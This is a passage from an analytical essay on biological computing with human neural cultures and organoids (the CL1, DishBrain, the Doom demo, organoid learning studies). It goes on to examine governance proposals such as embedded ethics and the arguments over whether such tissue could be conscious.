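TechSpot suggests that the larger figures come from coverage of DishBrain, and Smithsonian magazine does give about 800,000 cells for the Pong experiment. But this can't fully explain them, because the Dresden group apply the number to the CL1. They worked remotely, so they probably took the number from the company rather than counting the cells. Alternatively, one figure may refer to the cells placed on the chip and the other to those that survive. NUS Medicine's announcement gives no count.

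The totals in the table add up separate cultures. Twenty units contain twenty cultures, and the neurons in one have no biological connection to those in another, so a rack of 16 million neurons is not a single brain of that size. If a single culture could feel, the number of units would indicate how many subjects might be affected. The number of neurons in each culture bears on whether it could feel at all, and even the higher figure per culture is slightly below the roughly one million neurons in a honeybee's brain.

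### Power without a measure of work

The commercial argument for these machines is that they use little electricity. Stan (2026), in *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating*, reports the company's figures of about 25 watts for a CL1 and 800 to 1,000 watts for a full rack. A conventional server rack draws several kilowatts, and one packed with AI chips can draw more than a hundred. Hon Weng Chong, the chief executive, has said the system uses less energy than a handheld calculator. That makes sense only if he meant the cells alone, because a calculator needs far less than 25 watts.

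However, a low power draw does not show that a CL1 rack is efficient, because efficiency is the useful work done per unit of energy, and nobody has published a figure for the work a rack can do. The August announcement contains no energy figures or test results, although DayOne had listed performance and efficiency benchmarking as an early aim of the partnership. In *Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, a survey of the field, Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues (2026) count the lack of benchmarking methods among the field's fundamental limits.

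The grid-world experiment by Zhou and colleagues compared cultures on CL1s with a learning program, but it measured food found per step of practice, not energy use. A fair test would give a CL1 and a cheap conventional chip the same task and count all the electricity each system used. The CL1's total would include the electricity used by the ordinary computers that prepare the culture's input and interpret its output, which did a great deal of processing in the CL1's best-known demonstration.

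### What learned to play Doom

In February 2026, Cortical Labs posted a video of a CL1 culture playing Doom, a 1993 game in which the player walks through corridors and shoots enemies. Scientific American described its play as clumsy, with frequent deaths. Smithsonian magazine reported that the neurons came largely from Chong's own cells, though not from his brain.

Doom is much harder to turn into pulses than Pong, so the project let software learn how to do it. The researcher Sean Cole published the code in *doom-neuron* under the name SeanCole02, with answers to sceptical questions. The code has three parts that can change during training.

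The first is the encoder, an artificial neural network that receives the screen image and the distances to nearby walls. It sets the frequency and strength of the pulses at each of eight electrodes. Project documentation hosted by Mintlify gives ranges of 4 to 40 Hz and 1.0 to 2.5 microamperes, with the settings updated ten times a second. The culture comes next, and its connections may change in response to stimulation. The decoder comes last and counts spikes in eight groups of electrodes, then converts the counts into movements, turns and shots.

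A standard method called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains the encoder and decoder by trying out actions, then adjusting the software to make those that led to more reward more likely. The cells also receive feedback, as pulses that depend on how well the game is going. R&D World calls the neurons "a biological filter" in a system whose learning agent and reward loop run on ordinary hardware.

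A rise in the score could therefore come from the encoder, the decoder, the cells or some combination. DishBrain avoided most of this problem because its encoding and decoding rules did not learn. Cole recognises the problem but says that "the CL1 is doing the learning". As evidence, he reports that nothing was learned in two controls, one that replaced every spike count with zero and another that replaced each count with a random number.

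These controls do less than they appear to. The decoder used for the video gives each action a score by multiplying the eight spike counts by a set of weights and adding up the results:

score of an action = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈s₈

Here s₁ to s₈ are the counts and w₁ to w₈ are the weights for that action. If every count is zero, every score is zero whatever the weights are, so the software can't learn to choose one action over another. The first control was therefore bound to fail, whether or not living cells can learn. Random counts let the scores vary, but they contain no information about the game, so the software can't learn to shoot when an enemy appears.

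Both controls show that the decoder needs information from the cells to play well. But the culture could still be just a relay. Suppose pulses on one electrode reliably make cells fire near the electrodes for "attack", and this never changes. The encoder could learn to pulse that electrode whenever it detects an enemy, and the decoder could learn to read the resulting spikes as a shot. The system would get better at Doom without any change in how the cells respond, and replacing their spikes with zeros or noise would still ruin its play.

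Cole replies that the cells are not static, because earlier feedback alters how they respond to the same pulse. He is surely right that they change, but the changes could make the task harder. In the Dresden experiments, accuracy was lower on electrodes whose signals drifted.

His better evidence is that the reward still improved when he froze the encoder during testing, which rules out one of the two software explanations. But he gives no numbers and does not mention freezing the decoder, which can learn under the default settings. The published code also includes a comment, quoted in the Mintlify documentation, that a trainable encoder is needed for reasonable training. The documentation has a table of how the score should behave with real, zero and random spikes, but it includes no measurements.

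Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by replacing the culture with a model that responds like it but cannot learn. They would stimulate the cells in many ways before training, build a fixed model of their responses, including the noise, and train the same encoder and decoder with the model in place of the culture. If the model played Doom as well as the culture, there would be no reason to credit the cells with learning. If the culture did clearly better, its ability to change would be the likely cause. Researchers could also freeze the encoder and decoder, then compare cultures that receive feedback linked to the game with cultures that receive the same pulses at unrelated times.

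A chip without cells would also be worth testing, because one of the decoder's eight spike counts comes from the electrodes that deliver the pulses. If the machine counts any trace of a pulse as a spike, information could pass from encoder to decoder without going through a neuron. DishBrain's makers suspected the same problem in their pilot tests.

For now, the demonstration supports only the conclusion that living neurons can be an intermediate part of a system that plays Doom badly, and that their firing passes on information the system needs. I don't think it adds to the evidence from DishBrain that cultures can learn, and it is even weaker evidence on whether they can feel.

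### Who uses these systems, and for what

The users whose work is public are mostly researchers. The Dresden group studies communication networks and wants to know how best to send information into living tissue. The Honda Research Institute Europe took part in the grid-world experiment. NUS Medicine hopes to speed up drug discovery and research on neurological disease. This seems to me the most plausible use, because a drug for human neurons has to be tested on human neurons at some point, and a culture can be useful for that even if it is a poor computer.

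The companies hope for a wider market. Chong lists humanoid robotics, cybersecurity and fraud detection, and DayOne adds energy optimisation. The Cortical Cloud page mentions customer service. None of the companies has published a result showing that a culture does any of these jobs better than software.

Another company, FinalSpark, rents remote access to neural organoids through a service called the Neuroplatform. Jordan, Kutter and colleagues presented it in a 2024 paper as an open platform for research in "wetware computing". Like Cortical Labs' Cortical Cloud, it has a programming interface and lets users work without running a wet laboratory. The two services use different tissue, so results from one may not hold for the other.

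### What the sellers say about consciousness and ethics

Cortical Labs employees have discussed consciousness and the word "sentience" in academic papers, but customers are more likely to read the sales pages. On its Cortical Cloud page, the company describes neurons that learn "intuitively" and promises to monitor their health, but it does not discuss whether they could feel anything, who reviews customers' experiments or what uses it forbids. Sales pages rarely cover such things, and the company may well set limits in its contracts.

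Hogan and colleagues mention ethics once, when they list "ethical, scalable, and specific neural cells" as one of three things the technology requires. They say that methods for turning stem cells into neurons offer a way to provide them. This addresses where the cells come from, but not what customers may do to them afterwards. The guarantees in the interface paper are about timing and reliability. The interface limits stimulation frequency to 200 Hz, but a customer can still run a program that delivers noise for hours.

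When DayOne announced the Singapore project, it said the partners would identify "governance, biosafety and compliance frameworks" suited to the country. NUS Medicine did not name any in its announcement of the working rack five months later.

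## The case for building organoid intelligence with ethicists involved

Proponents of organoid intelligence expect worries about pain and consciousness to grow as the tissue becomes more complex, and they want ethicists working beside the biologists when that happens. They argue that the likely benefits justify building the systems, and that people close to the work are best placed to notice a moral problem early.

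Thomas Hartung and Lena Smirnova, two of the main advocates, work at the Johns Hopkins Center for Alternatives to Animal Testing. Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs co-authored their 2023 roadmap and makes a similar case with the philosopher Julian Savulescu and others in *The Technology, Opportunities and Challenges of Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Kagan, Gyngell et al.).

### What they hope to gain

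Many of the medical benefits do not depend on computing. *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence* (Hartung, Morales Pantoja and Smirnova, 2024) describes organoids that reproduce features of autism and Alzheimer's disease, organoids infected with Zika or HIV, and tests of drugs for glioblastoma, a brain cancer.

The argument for adding a computer is that brain tissue exists to process information. Kagan and colleagues point out that ordinary drug tests on cells measure chemical markers or firing, which do not capture this function. For example, a dementia drug might make firing look normal without restoring memory. A culture that could learn would help reveal the difference.

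In *Long-Term Potentiation and Closed-Loop Learning in Paired Brain Organoids*, Rountree, Schmidt and colleagues connected pairs of human organoids with guided axons and compared trained pairs with untrained ones. The trained pairs showed long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of connections that neuroscientists associate with memory, and the growth factor BDNF increased it. A drug company could use such a measurement even if the organoids never computed anything useful.

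Advocates also hope to spare animals. Kagan and colleagues appeal to a "subsidiarity principle", under which researchers should run each test on the suitable entity with the lowest moral status. They conclude that scientists should use neural cultures instead of animals wherever possible.

This argument works well for today's cultures if they feel nothing. But it assumes that a culture has a lower moral status than a mouse, and whether that will remain true is part of the dispute. WellBeing International, an animal welfare organisation, makes the related point that the "3Rs" of animal research (replacement, reduction and refinement) support substituting organoids for animals but do not fully address concerns about the organoids themselves.

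The claims about energy are the most ambitious. In the roadmap *Organoid intelligence (OI)*, Smirnova and colleagues compare the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, with the supercomputer Frontier, which draws 21 megawatts and, by their estimate, performs roughly as many operations a second. They also note that people can learn to judge whether two shapes are the same from about ten examples, while a machine-learning system in 2018 still failed after ten million.

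They estimate that a machine needs 10¹⁰ times as much energy as a person to learn a new task. They appear to have multiplied the ratio of a training cluster's power to a person's (a million watts to 100, or 10⁴) by a millionfold difference in the number of examples each needs.

However, these numbers are for people, not organoids. A person who learns from ten examples already has years of visual experience, and current AI models can also learn many tasks from a few examples after long training. Smirnova and colleagues say that the comparisons only illustrate how efficient brains are, and that a working organoid computer would have very different power demands because cell culture uses energy. The CL1 already draws more power than a human brain to support a single flat culture.

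### The 2023 roadmap

The roadmap's first target is to increase each organoid from fewer than 100,000 cells to about 10 million. This is difficult because, without blood vessels, nutrients diffuse only about 300 micrometres into the tissue, and cells deeper than that begin to starve. The group's present organoids are less than half a millimetre wide, so nutrients can reach every cell.

A hundred times as many cells at the same density would need a ball about 4.6 times as wide (the cube root of 100), or 2.3 millimetres. Its radius would be about 1.16 millimetres, and everything more than 0.3 millimetres below the surface would be out of reach:

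starved fraction = (0.86 / 1.16)³ ≈ 0.41

Without blood vessels, about two-fifths of the tissue would die, so Smirnova and colleagues want to use microfluidics, fine channels that bring in oxygen and growth factors and carry away waste. The same channels could deliver dopamine, serotonin and other neurotransmitters to specific parts of the tissue, letting engineers signal to it chemically as well as electrically.

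Larger organoids also need better recording devices. The Johns Hopkins group is developing soft shells that fold around an organoid and cover its surface with electrodes, like an EEG cap. To reach the interior, researchers could insert Neuropixels, thin silicon probes designed for mouse and rat brains. In an organoid one millimetre wide, such a probe could record from 384 sites at a time while displacing about 1.5 per cent of the tissue, but only about 14 per cent of the cells would be within its detection range. Even the best probes register fewer than 1 per cent of the neurons in range, since most neurons are silent most of the time.

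Engineers usually train an artificial neural network by calculating how to adjust each connection, but they cannot set the connections in living tissue one by one. Smirnova and colleagues see more promise in reinforcement learning, which would train the tissue through feedback.

They would also check whether the tissue has the molecular machinery for memory by measuring the expression of immediate early genes, which neurons switch on as they process information. They want 10 to 30 per cent of neurons to express these genes in response to an input, as happens in brain regions involved in memory. If nearly all the neurons did so, the response would look more like a seizure. In later stages, they would connect organoids to sensors, retinal organoids and one another.

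### What organoids have learned so far

When Smirnova and colleagues wrote the roadmap, they knew of no relevant study that had used brain organoids as learning systems. They define learning as showing a response to a stimulus more often and remembering it. This is a useful standard for the experiments that followed because it requires a change in the tissue.

In *Brain organoid reservoir computing for artificial intelligence*, published later in 2023, Cai and colleagues described Brainoware, a system that used a cortical organoid on a high-density electrode array. Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier (2025) explain in *Encoding Tactile Stimuli for Braille Recognition with Organoids* that Brainoware used features of speech to determine which electrodes stimulated the organoid and how strongly. Brainoware steadily improved at decoding Japanese vowels and chaotic time series, which are sequences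 of numbers that follow a rule but are hard to predict.

Brainoware is a reservoir computer. If x(u) is the organoid's firing in response to an input u, the external program's answer is:

y = W x(u)

Training adjusts only the weights W, so the software learns the labels. Repeated stimulation may also change the tissue in ways that make its patterns easier to tell apart.

The Braille experiment by Liu and colleagues divided the work in the same way. They used FinalSpark's rental service to access human forebrain organoids, each about half a millimetre wide and sitting on eight electrodes. A robotic arm slid a touch sensor over each of the 26 letters ten times at each of five depths, giving 1,300 recordings. Software converted each recording into electrical pulses for the organoid and counted its responses over the next half second, leaving out the first 10 milliseconds to avoid traces of the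 pulses. A support vector machine, a standard classification program, then chose a letter.

Accuracy was 61 per cent with one organoid and 83 per cent with three, compared with about 4 per cent for guessing. These are good scores for a signal that has passed through living tissue, but the experiment was open-loop, and it was the classifier that learned the alphabet. The gain from using three organoids is also what one would expect from giving a classifier 24 noisy measurements instead of eight.

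Liu and colleagues found that the three-organoid system handled added noise better than a program that read the stimulation pattern directly. This could be useful, though a fixed filter might do the same.

A 2025 study from the Johns Hopkins programme, *Human neural organoid microphysiological systems show the building blocks necessary for basic learning and memory*, looked for changes in the tissue itself. Alam El Din, Moenkemoeller and colleagues exposed organoids to chemicals and measured immediate early genes, connectivity, input-specific short- and long-term changes in connections, and criticality, a state in which activity neither dies out quickly nor spreads everywhere.

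The changes in connections happened in the tissue, so they cannot be attributed to a classifier. But strengthening a connection is not the same as performing a task, so "building blocks" is an accurate description. In their supplement, Alam El Din and colleagues list Hartung, Smirnova and three people affiliated with Cortical Labs as authors, so the result comes from inside the programme.

In the newest work, Ash Robbins, David Haussler and others at UC Santa Cruz (2026) trained organoids grown from mouse cells on the cart-pole problem, in which a player moves a cart from side to side to keep a hinged pole upright. According to Science News' *Clumps of mouse brain cells can learn to play a virtual game*, organoids that received coaching kept the pole up for at least 20 seconds nearly half the time. Those that received random training signals, or none, did so less than 5 per cent of the time.

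The University of California's *Organoid Training System and Methods*, a licensing page for the invention, reports that artificial reinforcement learning chose the training signals. For "most organoids", these signals worked better than random signals or no signals.

The software learned which signals to send, but there are two reasons to think the tissue changed as well. Random stimulation did not produce the same improvement, so the result depended on which signals the organoids received. The organoids also needed retraining after 45-minute breaks. Software keeps its settings over a break like that, so the skill probably depended at least partly on a temporary state of the tissue.

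This is the best evidence so far that an organoid can learn a task, but it falls short of the roadmap's definition because the organoids soon forgot what they had learned. DishBrain's flat cultures also started over each session. Haussler suggested to Science News that lasting memory may need more complex signals that the organoids lack, such as those from the brain's dopamine reward pathway.

### Does better computing bring the tissue closer to feeling?

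Haussler's suggestion of adding a reward system so that organoids remember more raises a difficulty for the programme, because in animals such systems are involved in motivation and pleasure as well as learning. Adding dopamine would not necessarily make the tissue feel pleasure, but sceptics could no longer cite the absence of reward circuitry as a reason to doubt that organoids are sentient.

Kagan and colleagues reply that intelligence is distinct from moral status. They discuss a view on which moral status depends on "evaluative sophistication", the capacity for a wide range of pleasant and unpleasant experiences. On this view, a neural culture could be highly intelligent without any moral status. They also cite blindsight, in which people respond to things they report not seeing, as evidence that a complex function can occur without reported experience.

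This argument is a good reply to anyone who infers feeling from a high score. It is less effective against the worry that building a more intelligent system could also produce feeling. Kagan and colleagues concede that the more sophisticated architecture needed for human-like intelligence may also allow more complex and morally valuable experiences.

Smirnova and colleagues say they want to reproduce functions related to learning and computing, not to recreate human consciousness, but the tissue may not develop as they intend. They also warn that feeding information into organoids could make them develop very differently, and that doing this while culturing them for longer could increase their cognitive capacities. Electrical stimulation promotes the maturation of brain organoids, according to *Opportunities and Challenges of Brain-on-a-Chip Interfaces*, so training might alter the tissue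 in ways that go beyond the task.

How much this matters depends on the kind of computer. A reservoir for recognising Braille needs varied, repeatable responses to pulses, but not a lasting memory, a reward system or control over its surroundings. Someone could build a useful one while deliberately keeping the tissue simple.

The roadmap's larger promises include continuous learning and fast decisions from incomplete information, which seem to require feedback, memory and richer connections. *The Physical Basis of Prediction* (2025), a proposal for training organoids with the help of a language model, goes further and treats the organoid as an embodied agent that must learn an internal model of its world. Theories of consciousness differ on whether these features matter, but several treat at least some as relevant.

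An organoid's size is a poor guide to whether it could be sentient. Smirnova and colleagues compare their organoids with the fetal brain at 12 weeks, when the developing neocortex has about 3 billion cells. Their target of 10 million cells is one three-hundredth of that. It is also about ten times the number of neurons in a honeybee's brain, although some of the organoid's cells would be glia.

### What the Baltimore Declaration promises

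*The Baltimore declaration toward the exploration of organoid intelligence* (Hartung, Smirnova and colleagues, 2023), the programme's public statement of principle, came out of an online workshop in February 2022. It calls on scientists to explore organoids as a way to understand the brain and develop new kinds of computing. Most of the short text describes these opportunities and the technical advances they require.

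One paragraph deals with ethics. The 43 authors want researchers to stay alert in case organoids become conscious in some form or degree, and to "mitigate and safeguard against this". They also mention the rights and interests of cell donors, and ask for "stringent, ongoing discussions" that include everyone with a stake in the work, take account of public values and lead towards an accepted ethical framework.

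Taken literally, the promise to safeguard against consciousness is demanding, because it covers any form of consciousness, including one without suffering. But the signatories do not say what would count as a warning sign, at what size or level of activity an organoid would need extra protection, or which result would require a group to stop. They also name nobody to check whether laboratories keep the promise, and set no penalty for breaking it. A signatory could therefore keep scaling up for years without clearly violating the declaration, as long as the discussions continued.

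In their 2024 paper, Hartung and colleagues summarise the declaration as a call to develop the field "while embedding ethics at each step of the way". This wording is stronger than the original call for discussion throughout development.

Eight of the authors disclosed commercial positions or interests. Hartung receives royalties from a patent on producing brain organoids, which is licensed to AxoSim. Smirnova consults for AxoSim, and two other signatories work there. Kagan disclosed his Cortical Labs shares here too. These interests are a reason to want promises that an outsider could check, though they do not make the declaration insincere.

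### How embedded ethics would work

Smirnova and colleagues propose a more definite form for the declaration's discussions, in which ethicists join the research team at the start and stay with it, identifying and analysing problems as they arise. A conventional review committee, by contrast, typically judges a plan before the work begins. An ethicist who attends laboratory meetings might learn within days that an organoid had produced an unexpected pattern of activity, and could raise the issue before the next experiment.

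They recognise that ethicists cannot speak for everyone. Embedded ethics has, in their words, "no inherent mechanisms" for finding out what the public values or acting on it. They therefore propose a three-way loop in which researchers describe a possible application, ethicists analyse it, and members of the public, including groups with a particular stake such as neurodiversity advocates, evaluate it. The public's views then inform the next round of work.

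Ongoing feedback from ethicists could change what a laboratory does. If researchers wanted to add a pain pathway to an assembloid, an ethicist might ask whether answering the medical question requires the whole pathway, and the group might agree to leave part of it out. Scientists are more likely to listen to a colleague who understands the experiment than to an outside critic.

But the procedure only lets ethicists and the public advise. Ethicists "identify, discuss, and analyze", and the public provides input. Smirnova and colleagues do not describe a vote on whether an experiment goes ahead, a right to halt one, or an independent body to hear a disagreement between an ethicist and the head of the laboratory. They want to engage the public partly to prevent adverse public reactions, and people consulted for that reason may have less influence than people who are free to say no.

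### Can an embedded ethicist stop the work?

An ethicist who depends on a project for a salary, data or publications has reasons not to end it. This matters even if few ethicists are dishonest. People who spend years with a team tend to share its sense of what is normal, and each small increase in complexity can look acceptable next to the last. Smirnova and colleagues anticipate part of this problem in what they call the "Greely Dilemma". Researchers build models of the human brain partly to avoid experimenting on people, but the better the models become, the more they raise the same ethical concerns.

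One of the replies from supporters is that nothing needs to be stopped yet. The International Society for Stem Cell Research states in its guidelines that there is no evidence that any brain organoid senses pain or is conscious, according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news outlet. The society also tells researchers to be aware of issues that may arise as organoids mature for longer or as laboratories join them together. This supports continuing work with present organoids, but it leaves open who should decide to stop if the evidence changes.

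Another reply is that ethicists inside the field also debate with people outside it. In April 2025 Hartung joined a panel of philosophers and bioethicists, one of them affiliated with Greece's national bioethics commission. The schedule in the International Neuroethics Society's *Organoid Intelligence* (2025) lists ten minutes for each speaker and fifteen for group discussion. Such meetings expose the research programme to criticism but have no authority over it. The circle of participants is also small. One of the other speakers, Tsutomu Sawai, had written with Kagan and Savulescu on synthetic biological intelligence.

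Stanford has tried a similar arrangement. According to Stanford Medicine's *Considering assembloids and organoids*, an initiative launched there in 2018 brings the neuroscientist Sergiu Pașca, who builds assembloids, together with the legal scholar Hank Greely and others to keep ethics at the centre of the work. Nearly 70 people from three continents later met at Asilomar in California to discuss oversight. One of the meeting's two supporters was the Stanford neuroscience institute whose organoid programme Pașca directs.

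Stanford University's report of the meeting, *2025 Asilomar Conference on Oversight of Neural Organoids* (2026), recommends that oversight draw on diverse sources of funding, which would reduce dependence on any one laboratory or company. It also calls for "low-burden" processes that "support rather than impede research". This is sensible for routine work but leaves open what happens when an experiment ought to be impeded.

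Kagan and colleagues give the most fundamental reply, which is that researchers will probably learn to identify morally important states in a culture only by developing the technology further. They therefore prefer anticipatory governance, which steers research towards good outcomes as evidence arrives, to "obstructive precautionary measures" that neglect the possible benefits. A ban that delayed a treatment for dementia, which affects more than 55 million people, would harm the patients who went without it.

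Nobody can validate a test for consciousness in cultures without having cultures to study, but this does not make every kind of development equally necessary. A laboratory could compare possible markers of consciousness in a few small organoids without building a 10-million-cell computer or renting cultures to the public. If researchers build the more advanced systems before they have working tests, they may create consciousness without being able to recognise it.

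Embedded ethics would be more convincing if, before moving to larger organoids, a group wrote down which findings would make it pause and gave someone outside the project the authority to enforce the pause. The embedded ethicists would still be useful because they would see the findings first. Hartung, Smirnova and Kagan could accept this and keep their main claim that ethics works best close to the research, but they would lose some control over when the research stops.

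## The case that neural cultures feel nothing

Many neuroscientists think today's neural cultures cannot feel. If so, nobody needs the power to halt an experiment for the cultures' sake. The German National Academy of Sciences has concluded that consciousness will not emerge in organoids in the foreseeable future. Wood, Wang and colleagues (2025) report this conclusion in *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids*, but argue against such confidence.

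Sceptics cite the tissue's small size and immaturity, the way people treat surgically removed brain tissue, and the idea that experience needs a body and a world. Some of these arguments show at most that present cultures feel nothing, while others would rule out feeling in any isolated culture, however advanced.

### Size and immaturity

The simplest argument runs as follows:

1. Every brain that we know to support experience has mature neurons, organised into specialised regions with long-range connections between them.
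2. No present neural culture has this organisation.
3. Therefore, we have no good reason to think that any present culture has experiences.

Nestor and Wilson (2025), in *Assessing the Utility of Organoid Intelligence*, write that an organoid has 100,000 to 200,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. They add that organoids lack thalamocortical loops, the two-way connections between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays signals to the cortex. They argue that even assembloids remain disorganised, because assembloids develop without the cues and spatial patterning of a living brain.

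The neuron count is the weakest part of this argument. Wood and colleagues write that organoids typically contain tens of millions of neurons, at least a hundred times Nestor and Wilson's figure. The total is also a poor guide to consciousness, because about four-fifths of the neurons in a human brain are in the cerebellum, yet people born without one are conscious.

The lack of organisation is harder to dismiss. The usual counter-evidence is that organoid activity resembles the EEGs of preterm babies. Croxford and Bayne (2024) reply in *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness* that this pattern, quiet periods broken by large synchronised waves, may prepare a brain for later cognition without producing any experience. The organoids that showed it were also highly simplified models of the cortex alone.

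The best reply to the argument from immaturity is that it applies only while organoids are immature. Wood and colleagues point out that heart organoids start to beat when they mature, and ask why consciousness should be the one brain function that never appears as brain organoids develop. They note that biologists doubted that human brain development could happen outside an embryo until organoids showed that much of it could. They would therefore put the burden of proof on the sceptics, at least for organoids and assembloids that combine several brain regions.

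This is a fair objection to anyone who says that organoids will never be conscious, but it gives little reason to think any are conscious now. The comparison with the heart is also weaker than it looks. A single heart muscle cell can beat in a dish, so a clump of them needs little organisation to do the same. Few people believe that a single neuron feels anything. A developing brain also depends on signals from a body, which an organoid does not receive however long it grows. Both sides need reasons for a confident prediction, and it is unclear why only the sceptics should have to give them.

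### Removed brain tissue

Surgeons sometimes remove living brain tissue when they treat epilepsy or a tumour, and laboratories can keep some of it alive for study. Harris, McGivern and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating neural organoids and AI*, use this practice to argue that worries about organoids are premature:

1. Removed brain tissue can be larger, more mature and better organised than an organoid, and may even have formed memories.
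2. People generally regard this tissue as non-conscious and without moral status.
3. An organoid has less of what might make tissue conscious.
4. Therefore, present organoids deserve no more concern than removed tissue does.

To be consistent, someone who worries about a half-millimetre organoid but not about a larger piece of adult cortex in the same lab should be able to explain the difference.

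However, the second premise describes a custom, which could be mistaken. People also seem less sure about removed tissue when there is more of it. In one experiment, researchers took pig brains from the skull up to four hours after death and restored some of their cellular functions, using a solution that suppressed neural activity. Bayne, Seth and Massimini argue in *Are There Islands of Awareness?* that if someone repeated this at body temperature without the suppressant and saw organised activity, the question of awareness would immediately arise. On their view, then, being outside a body doesn't settle whether tissue is conscious.

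The sceptics have better support from physiology than from custom. Bayne and colleagues describe experiments on cortical slabs, which are pieces of cortex that researchers disconnected from the rest of the brain. Slabs of 10 by 6 millimetres were mostly quiet, with a burst of activity about every 10 to 30 seconds. Slabs of 30 by 20 millimetres settled into a slow rhythm of about one wave a second, like that of dreamless sleep. So even mature cortex seems to fall into a sleep-like state when isolated. But the experiments also show that isolated tissue becomes more active as it gets larger, and organoid engineers want larger tissue.

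Brain tissue removed in surgery loses connections it relied on and slowly deteriorates, whereas an organoid grows its own connections over months, and a laboratory can train it during that time. The comparison with removed tissue therefore works better for an organoid as it is today than for what it might become.

### A body and a world

Croxford and Bayne make the most ambitious argument. They avoid relying on any one theory of consciousness and look for requirements that supporters of many theories could accept:

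1. Only a brain with a history of having a body and interacting with the world has a real chance of supporting consciousness.
2. A disembodied organoid, which has no sensory input or motor output, has no such history.
3. Therefore, a disembodied organoid has no real chance of being conscious.

To support the first premise, they observe that the only systems we know to be conscious are organisms with such a history. They compare consciousness to reading. A creature that had never encountered text might conceivably read, but every actual reader has had long practice with words. They also cite people born with cataracts in both eyes. If surgeons remove the cataracts after the age of 10, these patients have permanent difficulty seeing detail and shape. Adults who develop cataracts, by contrast, regain normal vision as soon as surgeons remove the cataracts, even decades later. The visual system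 apparently needs input at the right time to develop properly.

Dreams are consistent with the premise, which concerns the brain's history. A dreaming brain is largely cut off from its surroundings, but every dreamer has spent time awake in a body.

Croxford and Bayne add a second requirement, that a conscious system must be able to represent things. A pattern represents something only if some system uses it that way. Seaweed on a beach might spell "dragon", but it is not a word unless someone reads it as one. Likewise, an organoid might contain a pattern that resembles the brain's map of the body, but the organoid has no body to feel or move, so nothing in it uses the pattern as a map. Croxford and Bayne conclude that people who accept this requirement should worry more about laptops and self-driving cars, which clearly represent things.

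The analogies do not fully support the conclusion. Reading requires text by definition, but nothing in the definition of consciousness requires a body. The cataract patients see poorly but still have visual experience. Their case suggests that early deprivation impairs vision, but for the argument to work, deprivation would have to prevent experience altogether.

The sample is also limited, because until recently every working brain grew inside an animal. We would have observed the same link between bodies and consciousness whether the body was essential or merely always present. Harris and colleagues, who are sceptics themselves, call the usual arguments from embodiment "too simplistic". The first premise is still plausible, because so much of a brain's wiring depends on activity from the senses and muscles, but the evidence does not establish it.

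### Does a closed loop meet the requirement?

Croxford and Bayne limit their conclusion to disembodied organoids. They exclude organoids connected to a robot or computer, for which they say there may be a strong case for precaution, and organoids in animals. New Atlas' *Hybrid human-mouse brain created in landmark lab experiment* reports an example of the latter, in which human grafts grew to make up about 92 per cent of the cortical tissue in mice and connected with the brain and spinal cord.

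The exemption matters because DishBrain and the CL1 are closed-loop systems, and a simulated world could in principle provide the interaction that the argument requires. The ball in Pong is not real, but a person who plays a video game is still interacting with something, and the pulses that reach the culture are as physical as the light that reaches an eye.

A better objection is that the game gave DishBrain's cultures very little interaction with an environment. They received little more than the ball's position and controlled a single paddle. They had also grown and connected before they played, so the game did not shape their early development as sight shapes an infant's visual cortex.

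The game also did not affect the cells' survival, because they received the same nutrients whether the paddle hit or missed. An animal's brain, by contrast, dies if it fails to keep its body fed, warm and uninjured. Croxford and Bayne refer to neural states that have had to adapt to "regulating a body or tracking the contingencies of its environment". A culture that improves at Pong arguably tracks its environment a little, but it has no body to regulate.

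The evidence on the representation requirement is similarly mixed. Cells in the "motor" patches respond to activity that spreads from the "sensory" area, so one part of the culture may be using signals from another in a very limited way, even though it might seem that only the decoder uses them.

Today's closed-loop systems therefore barely meet the requirement, if they meet it at all. But an engineer could connect the tissue to sensors from its first weeks, give it many more ways to act, and make its oxygen supply depend on what it does. The argument from embodiment is therefore strongest for the organoids that medical researchers leave unconnected and weakest for the systems that companies sell as computers.

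### Islands of awareness

The requirement would be easier to assess if we knew what happens to consciousness when brain tissue loses contact with the world. Tim Bayne and colleagues use the term "island of awareness" for an experience that is neither shaped by sensory input nor able to affect movement. Bayne also co-wrote the case against organoid consciousness. His two positions are compatible, because a brain might need a body to develop consciousness but not to keep it.

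Some patients come close to such isolation. Severe Guillain–Barré syndrome, which attacks the nerves outside the brain, can completely paralyse people and cut off much of their sensory input. They may seem brain-dead, yet some later remember being vividly conscious. The anaesthetic ketamine can also block input from the body and surroundings while the patient has intense experiences.

These patients can report what happened because their brains reconnect, but a true island could never report anything. Bayne and colleagues discuss three candidates: whole brains kept alive outside the skull, organoids, and surgically disconnected hemispheres.

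The hemispheres come from hemispherotomy, an operation for severe epilepsy, usually in children. Surgeons disconnect the damaged cortex from the rest of the brain but leave the cortex in the skull with its blood supply. The other hemisphere continues to support the child's consciousness. The isolated hemisphere has had years of life in a body, so it is a better candidate for consciousness than any organoid.

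### What happens in a disconnected hemisphere

In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) studied EEG recordings of ten awake children from before and after surgery. Surgeons disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and a large region at the back and side of the brain in the other three.

The researchers measured how the strength of the brain's electrical activity falls as its frequency rises. They fitted a straight line:

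log P(f) = a + b log f

Here P(f) is the power at frequency f, a sets the overall level, and b is the spectral exponent. Doubling the frequency cuts the power to a quarter if b is −2 and to an eighth if b is −3. A more negative b means slow waves make up more of the activity, as in deep sleep and under general anaesthesia.

After surgery, the exponent became more negative in the disconnected cortex of all ten children (p = 0.0001) but did not change significantly in the matching cortex on the other side. Colombo and colleagues compared these values with recordings of 44 children without neurological abnormalities, both awake and asleep. Values on the connected side resembled those of wakefulness, while values on the disconnected side fell between those of the middle and deepest stages of non-REM sleep. The slow waves persisted between about 7 and 35 months after surgery.

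Colombo and colleagues conclude that the isolated cortex probably has "absent or reduced" awareness. They are right to be cautious. People woken from non-REM sleep report dreams in 12 to 45 per cent of cases, depending on the study. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, can be awake and conscious despite strong slow waves. Scalp electrodes could also miss a small region that is more active than its surroundings, and activity in the damaged cortex was already somewhat slow before the operation.

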